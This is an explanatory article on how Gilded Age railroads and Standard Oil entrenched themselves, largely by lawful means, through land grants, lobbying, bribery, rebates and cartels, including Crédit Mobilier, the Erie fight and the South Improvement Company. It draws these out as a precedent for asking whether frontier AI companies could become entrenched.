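# The trusts and railroads of the Gilded Age as a precedent for lawful corporate entrenchment by AI companies

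## What is lawful corporate entrenchment?

The Gilded Age was roughly the last three decades of the nineteenth century in the United States, when railroads joined the country into one market and a handful of industrial companies outgrew every private business before them. Historians took the name from a satirical novel about land speculation and political favours that Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner published in 1873. Standard Oil, the refining company that John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated in 1870, followed the railroads. Early in the twentieth century, the Bell System, the telephone network of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), also became dominant. A "trust" was strictly an arrangement in which the shareholders of several companies handed their shares to common trustees, but people at the time soon used the word for any dominant industrial combination.

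Lawful corporate entrenchment occurs when a company gains a position that rivals, voters, courts or regulators can no longer easily reverse, using means that the law at the time permits or at least leaves unpunished. The trusts and railroads of the Gilded Age won great influence over legislatures, courts and markets, much of it without breaking any law that was being enforced.

### Entrenchment and mere size

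Much of the legal writing on entrenchment concerns parties and policies rather than companies. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) starts from the idea that entrenchment makes political change harder than it otherwise would be, or should be. A policy that lasts simply because people still like it is not entrenched. The paper's example is the law against homicide, which is very old but which hardly anyone would call entrenched. Social Security, the American public pension, would be entrenched if a present majority would not enact it again in its current form, and it survives because the programme itself created a group of defenders powerful enough to block the change voters want.

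The same distinction applies to companies. A refiner that sells nine tenths of a country's kerosene because its kerosene is cheapest keeps that share only as long as customers choose to buy from it, so a company with a high market share can still be in a fragile position. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) gives the example of Blockbuster, the video rental chain. Its idea was easy to copy, but its network of local stores was a huge barrier to competitors until people could rent films over the internet, after which the stores no longer protected it. High profit is not a reliable sign of entrenchment either, since the hope of some temporary market power drives much innovation. Zingales also cites a ranking of governments and companies by their 2015 revenue, in which companies took 69 of the top 100 places and Walmart came ninth, but high revenue does not show that customers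 have lost the power to stop buying.

Zingales worries about a loop he calls the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that came to rule Florence, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. His starkest example is the East India Company, which was set up in 1600 for 15 years. When Parliament later chartered a competitor, some of the Company's stockholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The Company then lent the British Treasury £3.2 million, and the government granted the monopoly again, supposedly for a few years. Lobbying and bribes brought further extensions, until 1813 for most goods and 1833 for tea. The 15-year privilege had lasted 233 years, and each extension was an official act of the British state. This is a clear case of entrenchment, even without considering the Company's market share.

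A firm's size is still a warning sign. Zingales argues that market power gives a firm both more ability to influence politics and more need to, because it has more to lose from a hostile government. The firm may gain this influence without spending any money, since an official who hopes for a job in industry will listen to a firm that looks certain to be around in ten years. During the 2008 financial crisis, he writes, an implicit promise of a future job was credible from JPMorgan Chase and much less so from Citigroup, which many people expected to fail.

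### Three tests

A company is entrenched, rather than merely large, to the extent that it is hard for rivals to enter its market, for legislatures to change the rules that govern it, and for courts or regulators to enforce the existing rules. This test can be applied to any company at any date.

Rivals can enter if a competent newcomer with ordinary financing could take customers from the incumbent within a few years. Entry can be possible even when it is expensive. A second railroad between two cities cost a fortune, but promoters built quite a few. Rivals cannot enter when the incumbent controls something that the newcomer needs and cannot duplicate, such as the only track to a port, or when it can buy or ruin each newcomer in turn.

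For legislatures, the issue is whether a majority that wants a different rule can get one. Levinson and Sachs show that little of what obstructs such a majority has to be a formal legal barrier. Besides formal entrenchment, such as an unrepealable statute or a rigged electoral district, they describe functional entrenchment, which works through ordinary policy. Politicians can strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move a decision to a friendlier body. In 2011, for instance, Wisconsin's Republican legislature rewrote the state's collective bargaining law in a way that crippled the unions politically, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. A company cannot pass such a law itself, but it can fund friendly candidates, build a following of towns and suppliers that depend on it, and press for a dispute to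 go to the court or agency most likely to favor it.

If a legislature leaves a company alone because voters are content with it, nothing has gone wrong and the company passes this test. In records from before opinion polls, however, voters who were content can look much like voters whose demands were blocked, so historians have to infer the difference from evidence such as election results, petitions and bills that died in committee.

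Enforcement deserves a separate test because a statute can have little effect for years if the agency lacks money, judges read the law narrowly, or prosecutors have other priorities. In *Democracy's Long Game*, DiMaggio interviews the sociologist Paul Starr about Starr's book on entrenchment. Starr remarks that an arrangement looks securely fixed in law only while no determined opponent tries to undermine it. He was discussing democratic institutions, but the remark also applies to monopolies, since an antitrust statute that is barely enforced under one president can become a serious threat to them under the next.

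None of this gives a clear yes or no. Starr uses "entrenchment" as a neutral word for a high barrier to reversal, which can protect the rule of law as well as privilege. Entrenchment in his sense need not be permanent, but it differs from ordinary politics, in which the losers of one round can come back and fight the next. Levinson and Sachs offer two ways to measure the barrier. One compares the actual process of change with a process that would follow majority opinion more closely. The other compares how hard an arrangement is to undo now with how hard it was to create. The second suits companies rather well. If a legislature could charter a railroad in a single session, but its successors needed twenty years to get control of the railroad's rates, the railroad had become entrenched in between. Levinson and Sachs also admit that the line between entrenchment and normal politics starts to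 fade once functional means are counted, so much so that they doubt how useful the concept is. Their warning seems fair, and it is a reason to keep the three questions separate and say how long reversal took, rather than only label a company "entrenched".

### The institutions of the period

A corporation exists because a government allows it to. In the early republic, state legislatures granted corporate charters one at a time, by special act, and only around 319 corporations existed in 1800 (Teachout, 2026, *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*). People argued in public over whether a turnpike needed a corporation to build it. They had reason to be suspicious, since legislators' well-connected friends often got special terms. Democratic reformers and investors then pushed together for general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met certain requirements form a corporation by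 filling out forms and paying a fee. (Some Southern states before the Civil War excluded non-white people from this right.) New York passed the first such law in 1811, Connecticut followed in 1837, and nearly every state had one by the 1860s. Zingales credits the change with a large increase in the number of firms and in competition. It also weakened one of the states' controls over corporations shortly before economies of scale, first in railroads and then in oil refining, steel and chemicals, began to favour very large ones. Railroads still needed legislatures, because they wanted the public power to take private land along a route, and often public land and credit as well.

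Once a railroad was running, the law treated it as a common carrier, a business that must serve all customers on reasonable terms. Judges had long held ferrymen and carters to the same duty. But the duty came from case law and no agency enforced it, so a farmer who thought a freight rate unreasonable had to hire a lawyer and prove it in court, one shipment at a time.

The federal government had little capacity to regulate business in the early 1870s. It employed about 50,000 civilians, most of them in the post office. The Department of Justice had opened only in 1870, and no federal agency supervised railroad rates or company mergers. The states made most of the rules for business, but railroads crossed state lines and each state's authority ended at its own border.

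State legislatures, rather than voters, elected US senators until direct election became part of the Constitution on 8 April 1913, according to the National Archives' *17th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*. A member of the House had first proposed the change in 1826, but it gained little support until late in the century. By then several legislatures had deadlocked over their choice and left Senate seats empty for months or even years. In other states, the National Archives also note, political machines (party organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes) had taken control of the legislature. A company with influence over the members of one statehouse could gain influence over two senators, who voted on federal statutes and on the appointment of federal judges. In 1889 the magazine *Puck* printed a cartoon by Joseph Keppler that described the Senate as a body of, by and for the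 monopolists.

### Four legal classes of conduct

Whether Gilded Age companies rose "by legal means" depends on the conduct and the year in question. Their conduct falls into four classes.

Some of the methods that Gilded Age trusts and railroads used to entrench themselves were lawful and still are. Railroads, for example, hired lawyers to lobby state legislative committees for favourable bills, as companies do today.

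Other conduct was lawful until a later law banned it. Corporate gifts to federal candidates are the clearest example. In 1905, a New York State inquiry into the insurance business accidentally uncovered evidence that the New York Life Insurance Company had given $48,700 to Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 presidential campaign. No federal law forbade such gifts until the Tillman Act of January 1907. The practice was significant, as Zingales reports that legal campaign spending, relative to the size of the economy, peaked at the end of the nineteenth century.

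Other conduct, especially bribery, was illegal, but the authorities mostly tolerated it. Collis Huntington, who helped build California's railroads, held that when a politician won't do right without being paid, "it is a man's duty to go up and bribe". Zingales takes the quotation from Matthew Josephson's 1934 book on the robber barons. Huntington died in 1900 without ever being convicted of bribery.

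The last class is unlawful conduct that courts punished. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction for paying rebates on sugar shipments. A rebate was part of the published freight rate that a railroad secretly paid back to a favoured shipper.

Whether a practice is lawful can depend on the year, as railroad rebates show. In the 1870s, a shipper could argue that rebates violated a railroad's duty as a common carrier, but courts disagreed about this and no federal statute settled it. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 prohibited rebates on traffic between states, but railroads kept paying them with little risk of punishment. After Congress strengthened the ban in 1903, convictions and fines followed.

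The distinction between lawful and unlawful influence matters because each calls for a different remedy. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, a 2026 essay for the British magazine Prospect, Zuckerman writes that the trusts often kept up their monopoly prices by bribing politicians to look the other way. If the trusts relied mainly on bribery, the laws were adequate and the country lacked honest prosecutors. If they relied mainly on lobbying, campaign gifts and friendly statutes, better enforcement would have changed little, and the remedy had to come from new laws, which the companies' allies in the legislatures could block.

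Nobody can settle this by counting cases, because people who pay bribes try to leave no record, so the known cases must be fewer than the real ones. Legal and illegal conduct also overlapped, since a legislature whose members had taken bribes could still pass a valid act. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not cancel a huge land sale at the expense of later, innocent buyers, even though bribery had carried the original sale through the legislature. "Largely by legal means" is therefore best read as a claim about what the companies ended up holding. Their charters, land grants, mergers and favourable judgments were mostly legally valid, even where bribery had helped to secure them, and a later legislative majority could not simply declare them void. The bribery itself was always unlawful, but when nobody prosecuted it, it served a company as well as lawful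 methods did.

### Twelve dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1862 | Congress charters the Union Pacific and offers land and loans for a railroad to the Pacific |
| 1871 | Illinois creates a state commission to regulate railroads and grain warehouses |
| 1877 | The Supreme Court, in *Munn v. Illinois*, upholds a state's power to limit what grain warehouses charge |
| 1882 | Standard Oil's owners place their companies under a single trust agreement |
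| 1887 | Congress passes the Interstate Commerce Act and creates a federal commission to oversee railroads |
| 1890 | The Sherman Antitrust Act outlaws combinations in restraint of trade |
| 1903 | The Elkins Act strengthens the ban on rebates |
| 1906 | The Hepburn Act gives the federal commission power to set maximum railroad rates |
| 1907 | The Tillman Act bans corporate gifts to federal candidates |
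| 1911 | The Supreme Court upholds the breakup of Standard Oil |
| 1913 | The Seventeenth Amendment gives voters the election of US senators |
| 1984 | AT&T gives up its local telephone companies under a settlement with the government |

Federal limits on these companies came slowly. The first federal commission came 25 years after the Pacific railroad charter, and it could not set a maximum rate for another 19 years. The Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil 29 years after the company's trust agreement. Zingales would date effective limits on corporate political power even later. In his account, the Tillman Act and the Clayton Act of 1914, which made antitrust enforcement easier, only began to limit that power. He places the stronger measures in the 1930s, when Congress separated commercial from investment banking and broke up the pyramids of holding companies (corporations whose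 main business is owning shares of other corporations) that controlled electric and gas utilities.

### The question about AI companies

Several recent writers compare the Gilded Age with the present. Zuckerman, who teaches public policy and communication at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compares AI companies directly with the railroads and the trusts. The economist Paul Krugman's *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* (2026) compares today's richest Americans with the robber barons, but does not discuss AI companies as such. *AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) takes as its model the farmers' movement that opposed the railroads.

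Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Could one or a few of them, by mostly lawful means, reach a position where rivals cannot enter the market, legislatures cannot change the rules, and courts or regulators cannot enforce them? And if the checks that worked on the railroads and trusts took decades, could comparable checks work on AI companies before they become entrenched?

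## How did railroads win influence over legislatures?

### Land grants and federal bonds

A railroad across the thinly settled country between the Missouri River and California would have few customers for years, and most private investors stayed away. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 therefore gave two companies a right of way and ten square miles of public land for each mile of track. The Union Pacific was to build west from Omaha and the Central Pacific east from Sacramento. Congress also lent them federal bonds, which they could sell for cash: $16,000 for each mile on the plains, $32,000 on the high ground between the mountain ranges and $48,000 in the mountains. When investors still held back, a second act in 1864 doubled the land grants and let the companies issue an equal amount of their own bonds, with a claim on the railroad that came before the government's.

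These grants were lawful. In the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, the economist Murray Rothbard, an opponent of such subsidies, put them at 12 million acres and $27 million in bonds for the Union Pacific, and 9 million acres and $26 million for the Central Pacific. The bonds were loans that the companies had to repay with interest after thirty years. So even after the tracks met in Utah in 1869, Congress was still a creditor of both companies and could pass another law about the debt. Much of the railroads' later political work aimed to prevent such a law.

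### Passes, fees and bribes

The cheapest favour was a free pass. Carrying one more passenger cost a railroad almost nothing, but a pass saved real money for a legislator who travelled between his home and the capital all winter. Stuart Daggett wrote in *Chapters on the History of the Southern Pacific* (1922) that Californians generally knew the company gave passes to legislators, congressmen and judges. Newspaper editors got them too, often in return for advertising space. Passes were lawful at first, but Pennsylvania's constitution of 1874 and California's of 1879 forbade them for state officials, and Congress restricted them nationally in 1906.

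A railroad could put a lawyer who also sat in a legislature on retainer and pay him for legal work without ever mentioning a vote. The law mostly allowed this. Huntington, the Central Pacific's chief agent in the East, considered it legitimate to employ members of Congress while they had railroad bills before them, according to Daggett. Executive officials took such money as well. Richard Olney had been general counsel of one railroad and stayed on its payroll while he was US attorney general, according to *Trains in Vain*, The Nation's review of Richard White's history *Railroaded*. In that office, he helped the railroads break the Pullman strike of 1894.

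Paid lobbying was lawful too. Huntington's chief assistant in Washington, General Franchot, at one time earned $20,000 a year plus a liberal expense account. Huntington would hand him $5,000 or $10,000 at a time without asking where it went. The company's clerks entered such sums as "Expense" or "Legal expense", so the accounts could not show whether the money went to lobbying or bribery. Daggett calculated that the Central Pacific's general and legal expenses averaged over $500,000 a year between 1875 and 1885. When a federal commission asked in 1887 what the money had bought, Leland Stanford, the company's president, replied only that the company would leave any disputed vouchers out of its settlement with the government.

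A federal statute of 1853 made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to give a member of Congress anything of value to influence his vote. The same penalty applied to a member who accepted it. Selling a member shares below their value could be legal or criminal, depending on what the seller intended. Daggett thought the Central Pacific's owners probably paid outright bribes in at least two cases, a San Francisco subsidy vote in 1863 and their dealings with California's railroad commission of 1880. One commissioner bought a ranch in April 1881 and sold it that September to the Southern Pacific's treasurer at a profit of about $100,000. A legislative committee found the sale suspicious and concluded that a second commissioner, who had suddenly grown rich, must have taken bribes.

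### Crédit Mobilier

The men who controlled the Union Pacific expected to make their money from building the line, since nobody knew whether running it would be profitable. By 1864 they had taken over a Pennsylvania corporation, the Crédit Mobilier of America, and turned it into a construction company. As managers of the railroad, they then agreed to the price it would pay their own company for the work.

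A House committee under Luke Poland of Vermont worked out why the Union Pacific's insiders wanted a high construction price. Congress had let the railroad issue bonds that ranked ahead of the government's claim, but only to pay for building. The insiders could not sell those bonds and keep the money, but they could contract with themselves at a price that used up the whole issue and divide the surplus as construction profits. In *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873), Poland called any unreasonable profit made this way as much a fraud on the government as pocketing the money directly. The main contract, of August 1867, covered 667 miles at $42,000 to $96,000 a mile, or $47 million in total. American Heritage puts Credit Mobilier's charges at roughly twice the cost of the road. The true profit is hard to determine because much of the payment came in Union Pacific stock and bonds of uncertain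 value.

The contract was in the name of Oakes Ames, a congressman from Massachusetts. In December 1867 he began to offer other members Crédit Mobilier shares at face value plus a few months' interest. Insiders already thought the shares worth double that, and within two months three or four times as much. Ames wrote that he meant to place them "where it will do most good to us". Some members paid for their shares, but the committee found that William Kelley of Pennsylvania and James Garfield of Ohio, the future president, did not. Ames held ten shares for each of them and collected one dividend of 80 percent in bonds and another of 60 percent in cash. After subtracting the price of the shares, he sent each man a cheque for the remaining $329.

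Congress had chartered the Union Pacific five years before Ames distributed the shares, so he could not have been buying votes for its charter, as Rothbard writes. When buyers worried about a conflict of interest, Ames assured them that the company needed nothing more from Congress, and the committee thought he believed this. He feared hostile laws. On 9 December 1867 a Wisconsin congressman had introduced a bill to regulate rates on the Pacific railroad, and one of Ames's letters referred to it. In a passage that American Heritage quotes, Ames argued that anyone who read the law would see "that we should not be interfered with", but that members seldom read it unless they had an interest in doing so. He was buying the attention of members, most of whom already favoured the railroad. The committee could not find that the shares had changed any member's official conduct, but such influence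 is hard to detect because, as Poland pointed out, a quiet word to colleagues often counts for more than a vote.

The scandal broke in 1872, after a disappointed investor sued and Ames's letters reached the press. Poland's committee recommended that the House expel two members, Ames and James Brooks of New York. Brooks was a government director on the Union Pacific board, and the law barred such directors from holding the railroad's stock. He had taken 150 Crédit Mobilier shares and put them in his son-in-law's name. The committee judged that the evidence would have justified convicting both men under the 1853 statute. In February 1873 the House censured them instead of expelling them, and both died within about three months. A Senate committee recommended expelling James Patterson of New Hampshire, but his term ran out before the Senate acted. Nobody went to prison. A contemporary newspaper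 article, *Credit Mobilier*, complained that Poland's committee was offering the country two scapegoats.

Congress also ordered a lawsuit to recover the construction profits. The Supreme Court rejected it at the end of the decade, ruling that the government's loan was not yet due, so the insiders kept their money.

### The Erie fight of 1868

A few months after Ames started selling his shares, two groups of railroad men fought over a bill in Albany, New York's capital. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who controlled the New York Central, had set out to buy a majority of the shares in a rival line, the Erie. Three of the Erie's directors, Daniel Drew, Jay Gould and James Fisk, responded by creating more shares. State law did not let a railroad issue new stock at will, but it did let one borrow money to finish and equip its line, and let the lenders exchange their bonds for stock. The directors issued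 $10 million of bonds, supposedly for improvements, and had them exchanged for 100,000 shares. They sold the shares on the market while Vanderbilt was buying, so he spent millions without getting a majority.

Each side then found judges willing to issue orders against the other. When a judge friendly to Vanderbilt ordered the arrest of the Erie directors for contempt, they fled to New Jersey with several million dollars in cash.

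Their allies in Albany introduced a bill to declare the new stock valid. In late March the Assembly rejected it by 83 votes to 32. Gould then travelled to Albany. Newspapers reported that he brought half a million dollars, and it was widely believed that Vanderbilt's agents were bidding against him. In April Vanderbilt gave up the contest, and the legislature passed a similar bill, with only a handful of Assembly members opposed. The act legalised the disputed stock and prohibited the Erie and the New York Central from sharing directors. Because of that prohibition, a member who had taken money could still tell his voters that he had opposed a monopoly.

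Bribery was a crime in New York too, but investigators proved little. Gould told a state committee in 1873 that he had been a Republican in Republican districts and a Democrat in Democratic ones, and had always supported the Erie. The statute was valid whatever he paid, and it legalized a stock issue that the courts might otherwise have cancelled. Neither railroad controlled the legislature, though. Its members could hold out for payment because two rich companies wanted opposite things from them.

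### Huntington's letters to Colton

Huntington, Stanford, Mark Hopkins and Charles Crocker controlled the Central Pacific, and in the 1870s they were extending a second line, the Southern Pacific, towards Arizona. From 1874 to 1878 Huntington wrote several hundred letters to David Colton, their financial director in San Francisco. He expected the partners to read such letters and throw them away, but Colton kept his. After Colton died, his widow sued the partners over her share of the business, and the letters became evidence. About 200 of the nearly 600 letters entered the court record, according to Joseph Moore's pamphlet against the railroad, *How Members of Congress Are Bribed*.

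The railroad's enemies printed many of the best-known extracts, and their texts do not always agree, so some caution is needed. In *How Congressmen Are Bribed*, another hostile pamphlet, Huntington writes that two politicians whom a rival had won over could be switched back with "proper arguments", where Moore's text has "proper arrangements". However, the two pamphlets and Daggett's history agree on the substance of most letters, and the letters were not written for publication.

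Much of what Huntington described was ordinary, if cunning, lobbying. He tried to get about 25 Southern congressmen to tour his lines at the company's expense, which he estimated at $10,000 or more. Some did not like to accept an invitation from a railroad, so he had Colton get prominent San Franciscans to invite them. He sent agents to Virginia and New York to get the legislatures there to pass resolutions against railroad subsidies, which he expected to sway two members of a House committee. In March 1877 he spent two days in Washington arranging the membership of the Senate's railroad committee and came away with "just what we want".

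Other letters are harder to explain innocently. Huntington asked whether the governor of Arizona could call the legislature together and grant the charters he wanted "at a cost of say $25,000". He believed $200,000 would get one of his bills through Congress but doubted the bill was worth that much. He proposed paying William Carr, a California political boss, $10,000 to $20,000 a year if Carr would promise in writing to control his friends in Washington. In November 1877 he wrote that if Congress did not hurt the company that session, "it will be because we pay much money to prevent it".

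Huntington later denied that any of this meant bribery and claimed he had told his agents never to use money illegally. In one letter he assured Colton that he kept on "high ground", so that no investigation could hurt them. This may mean that he broke no law, or only that he left no evidence. Daggett gave the denials less weight than the unguarded letters. That seems right, although none of the published extracts records Huntington giving a congressman money for a vote.

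### Rivals and creditors

Huntington worried most about Thomas Scott, president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, who wanted a federal subsidy for the Texas and Pacific, a southern route that would compete with Huntington's lines. Scott's best argument was that the Southern Pacific was just a branch of the Central Pacific, built to keep competitors out. This was true, and Huntington had tried for years to hide it. In 1878 he complained that Scott had nearly convinced the country of it, but Scott never got the subsidy. Huntington also reported that Scott's people had offered one congressman $1,000 down, $5,000 when the bill passed and $10,000 in bonds, though this claim comes from a rival lobbyist.

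In *Corporations, Corruption, and the Modern Lobby* (2009), the historian Richard White uses the feud to argue that corporations took over the political process to compete with each other. He read the railroad men's private mail for *Railroaded* (2011). Opponents in the 1880s pictured the railroads as an octopus with a tentacle in every statehouse, but White preferred "a group of fat men in an Octopus suit fighting over the controls".

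The railroads' finances also kept them on the defensive. The western railroads depended on borrowed money and sold one kind of bond after another to investors in the eastern states and Europe. Talk in Congress about a company's debts could frighten these lenders, so a company that was short of money needed friends there just to keep going. In the autumn of 1877, Huntington doubted that he could get through the session in Washington and also meet his January interest and bills with less than $2 million. By February 1878, he wrote, reports of the Central Pacific's debts had made it almost impossible to borrow on its credit.

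Several of the transcontinental companies failed, some more than once, but The Nation's review stresses that the men at the top lost little when this happened. A bankrupt railroad went into receivership, where managers under a court's authority ran it and it stopped paying interest to its bondholders. It could then undercut solvent rivals, and the courts treated strikes against it as an offence. The quarrels among the railroads didn't give the public much control over them either. White found that the railroads' opponents could win elections, particularly in the West, but that a railroad would often adopt one of their proposals when it saw a chance to cripple a competitor.

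### Control or access?

Huntington could get a meeting with almost anyone in Washington. He once talked the secretary of war out of a decision in about twenty minutes, by his own account, and then called on three other cabinet members and the president. Yet he could not stop the law he feared most, which made the Pacific railroads set aside part of their earnings each year to repay the federal loan. He fought the bill from 1876 and delayed it for two years, during which he got the Senate committee he wanted, but Congress passed it in 1878 and the president signed it. Huntington said the president "was not big enough to veto it". The companies challenged the act in court and lost. In his letters that spring and summer, Huntington called this Congress the worst set of men ever assembled, which suggests that he did not control it.

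Railroads came closer to control in California. In 1873 Eugene Casserly, one of the state's US senators, described the Central Pacific as a third party that held the balance between Democrats and Republicans, with its own managers, editors and orators. Casserly was an opponent of the railroad, but Huntington said something similar in 1890, after he had replaced Stanford as president of the Southern Pacific. He told a reporter that a man who wanted to be a constable thought he first had to ask permission at the company's offices in San Francisco. Huntington was trying to embarrass Stanford, whom the legislature had sent to the US Senate in place of one of Huntington's friends, but Stanford did not deny the claim.

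Even there, Daggett thought the public overestimated how much the company spent on buying votes. Bribery was clumsy and hard to hide, and a railroad had other ways to influence politicians. It could find jobs for a politician's supporters or give a friendly merchant a better rate. It could also, without committing a crime, warn a legislator whose district had no railroad yet that a hostile law might delay construction.

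## How did Standard Oil gain control of oil refining?

Railroads gave favoured merchants lower freight rates for commercial as well as political reasons, and Standard Oil profited from this more than any other refiner. It shipped crude from the Oil Regions of north-western Pennsylvania to its refineries in Cleveland, then shipped much of the kerosene to New York for export, so it paid freight twice on the same oil.

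Standard refined about 4 percent of the country's oil in 1870, according to *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company* (Montague, 1904). Montague, who worked from the reports of official investigations, credits this early success to efficiency. A refinery needed about $500,000 of capital to reach the lowest costs, and Rockefeller was among the first to merge small plants on that scale. But other large refiners soon made the same improvements, and the industry had more capacity than it could use. In *The Rise of the Standard Oil Company*, a chapter of her hostile but well-documented history, Tarbell (1904) estimates that refineries could process three barrels for every barrel the wells produced. Rockefeller's margin, out of which he paid for manufacturing and transport, fell from 43 cents a gallon in 1865 to about 17 cents in 1870, so a better freight rate could now decide which refiners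 survived.

Cleveland's refiners could ship by lake and canal for much of the year, so the Lake Shore Railroad, part of the New York Central's system, had to compete for their traffic. Around 1868 the Lake Shore's vice-president gave a rebate to Rockefeller's firm, which became Standard Oil. A competitor, Mr Alexander, suspected this and complained to another line, which agreed to return 15 cents of the 40 cents he paid on each barrel of crude from the wells. He never got a rebate on oil going east. The railroad told him he could have Standard's rate if he shipped as much as Standard did.

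The uncertain legality of rebates was a smaller risk for Standard than for the railroads. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, writes that the common law generally forbade railroads from granting discriminatory rebates but did not forbid shippers from accepting them. His source is Standard Oil's own brief to the Supreme Court, so this is the reading most favorable to the company. But Congress did not generally make shippers liable for accepting rebates until 1903, so if a rebate was illegal in 1870, the railroad was the one breaking the law.

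### The South Improvement Company

In January 1872 a small group of refiners from Cleveland, Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and New York secretly took over a shell corporation, the South Improvement Company. Rockefeller and his associates held 900 of its 2,000 shares. The Pennsylvania legislature had chartered the company the year before, with power to enter almost any business except banking. Its president, the railroad official Peter Watson, later told a congressional committee that the charter was "a sort of clothes-horse to hang a scheme upon".

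The scheme was a set of contracts with the three railroads that carried oil to the coast. The Pennsylvania Railroad's contract is dated 18 January 1872, and the House of Representatives' *Proceedings in Relation to Trusts* (1888) reproduces it in full. It set new, much higher open rates and gave the company a rebate on every barrel it shipped. The company would also get an equal drawback, a payment out of its competitors' freight charges, on every barrel that anyone else shipped. Each day the railroad would send the company copies of the way-bills for all petroleum on its lines, showing the sender, receiver, quantity and rate. The railroad also promised to raise or lower its rates to protect the company from competition, "as far as it legally may".

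In return, the company would divide the eastbound oil traffic, giving 45 percent to the Pennsylvania and 27.5 percent each to the Erie and the New York Central. This made it the railroads' "evener", as the role was then called. The contract was to last at least five years.

For example, the open rate for crude from the wells to New York was $2.56 a barrel. A member of the group would have paid $2.56 and got back $1.06, for a net freight of $1.50. A rival would have paid the full $2.56, and the railroad would have passed $1.06 of it to the South Improvement Company, keeping $1.50 in both cases.

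With the rebate alone, the rival paid $1.06 more per barrel than the group. The value of the drawback depended on how much oil the rivals still shipped. If they shipped as much as the group, it was worth another $1.06 on each of the group's barrels, which cut the group's freight to 44 cents a barrel and widened the gap to $2.12. If they shipped only a quarter as much, it added about 27 cents. The drawback was therefore worth most at the start, when most refiners were still outside the group.

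A Cleveland refiner outside the group would have paid 80 cents a barrel to bring crude in and $2.00 to send refined oil on to New York. A member would have paid 40 cents and $1.50. The outsider would have paid somewhat more than 90 cents extra on each barrel of refined oil, since it took more than one barrel of crude to make. In *The Oil War of 1872*, the next chapter of her history, Tarbell puts a refiner's profit in 1871 at about 52 cents a barrel. No outsider could have made up that gap by running his refinery better. These rates were maximums, and the contract called for open rates close to the net rates members paid, but only so far as this suited the South Improvement Company.

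No court ruled on the contracts. The charter was valid, but the drawbacks were hard to reconcile with a common carrier's duty. The words "as far as it legally may" suggest that the lawyers who drafted the contract knew this.

### The Cleveland purchases

Once Rockefeller had the contracts, he visited his Cleveland competitors one by one. He told them the scheme was bound to work and offered to buy their refineries for cash or Standard Oil stock, at a price his own appraisers would set. By Tarbell's count, at least 21 of the city's 26 refineries sold to Standard within three months. Standard's capacity rose from about 1,500 barrels a day to 10,000, more than a fifth of the national total. The Supreme Court later counted 35 or 40 Cleveland refineries, of which Standard acquired all but three or four in 1871 and 1872.

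Several sellers testified that they had sold out of fear. Alexander's firm valued its works at $150,000 and got about $65,000. Robert Hanna and his partners had paid $75,000 for theirs and had earned about 30 percent a year on it, but when they asked the railroad for Standard's rates, its manager said only a shipper as large as Standard could get them. They sold for $45,000. Sellers with a grievance may have overvalued their plants, and in such an overbuilt industry some refineries were surely worth less than they had cost. Standard objected that some purchases began in late 1871, before anyone had signed the contracts, and that no oil ever shipped under the contracts. Crane answers that the parties had settled the terms by late 1871 and that the threat worked without any shipments. His argument is persuasive because Rockefeller gave the freight contract, not his own lower costs, as the reason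 to sell.

Buying a competitor was lawful in 1872, and there was no federal or state antitrust statute that a prosecutor could have used to challenge twenty such purchases together. The pressure behind the purchases might have amounted to a conspiracy at common law, but no court considered the question.

### The producers' blockade

The secret came out on 26 February, when clerks on the Lake Shore railroad put the new rates into effect without knowing that they were confidential. The next day about 3,000 people met at the opera house in Titusville, in the Oil Regions. The producers formed a union, agreed to start no new wells for sixty days and refused to sell crude to anyone they knew to be in the South Improvement Company, even at a dollar a barrel above the market price. Refineries in Cleveland closed for lack of oil. The producers also kept 1,000 men ready to march on the state capital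 and sent a committee to Congress, which opened an inquiry.

The railroads soon gave way. When a committee of oil men met Thomas Scott of the Pennsylvania Railroad on 18 March, he offered them a contract like the one they had come to stop. They said they had no legal authority to sign one, and Scott replied that the legislature was in session and they could get a charter within days. The committee refused. On 25 March the railroads cancelled the contracts and promised equal rates for everyone, without rebates or drawbacks. On 6 April the Pennsylvania legislature repealed the company's charter.

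The producers' blockade defeated the scheme within six weeks because they controlled the crude that both the refiners and the railroads needed. But the settlement left Rockefeller with the refineries he had bought, and Congress passed no law. Montague reports that, despite the promise of equal rates, the railroads soon resumed special rates for large shippers at the request of refiners who had signed the March agreement.

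### A cartel of railroads

The railroads seem to have had little to gain from helping one customer grow so large that it could dictate terms to them. Tarbell suggested that the refiners had bullied, persuaded or bribed the railroads, but Crane finds little support for bribery, and Montague knew of no investigation that had proved it. However, three of the men who became Standard stockholders in January 1872 were officers and shareholders of railroads that served Cleveland, which was a conflict of interest but not a crime.

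Granitz and Klein (1996) offer a better explanation in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*. In their account, Standard monopolized oil in the 1870s by organizing a cartel in transport, where entry was hard. Almost anyone with some capital could build a refinery, but only a few railroads ran from the wells to the coast. Together the railroads could charge a monopoly price, as long as none secretly undercut the others.

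The railroads had never managed to keep such agreements on their own. Montague describes how their agents met every year to set rates between Chicago and New York and then broke the agreement, so that rates for one class of freight fell from about 80 cents per hundred pounds in December to about 25 cents by late summer. Scott told the oil men that the railroads had tried to make a similar agreement for oil and had always failed. They therefore wanted a large refiner to act as an "evener." If one line carried more than its agreed share, the refiner moved its own oil to the other lines until the shares were right again, so a line gained nothing by cutting its rates.

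This only worked if the evener shipped enough oil to offset everyone else's. So the railroads helped Standard buy other refineries, and they charged outsiders high rates to keep new refineries from opening. Standard then sold refined oil at a monopoly price and bought crude cheaply because producers had few other buyers. But Granitz and Klein conclude that Standard had no independent market power in refining, and that its power over prices disappeared whenever the railroads' cartel broke down.

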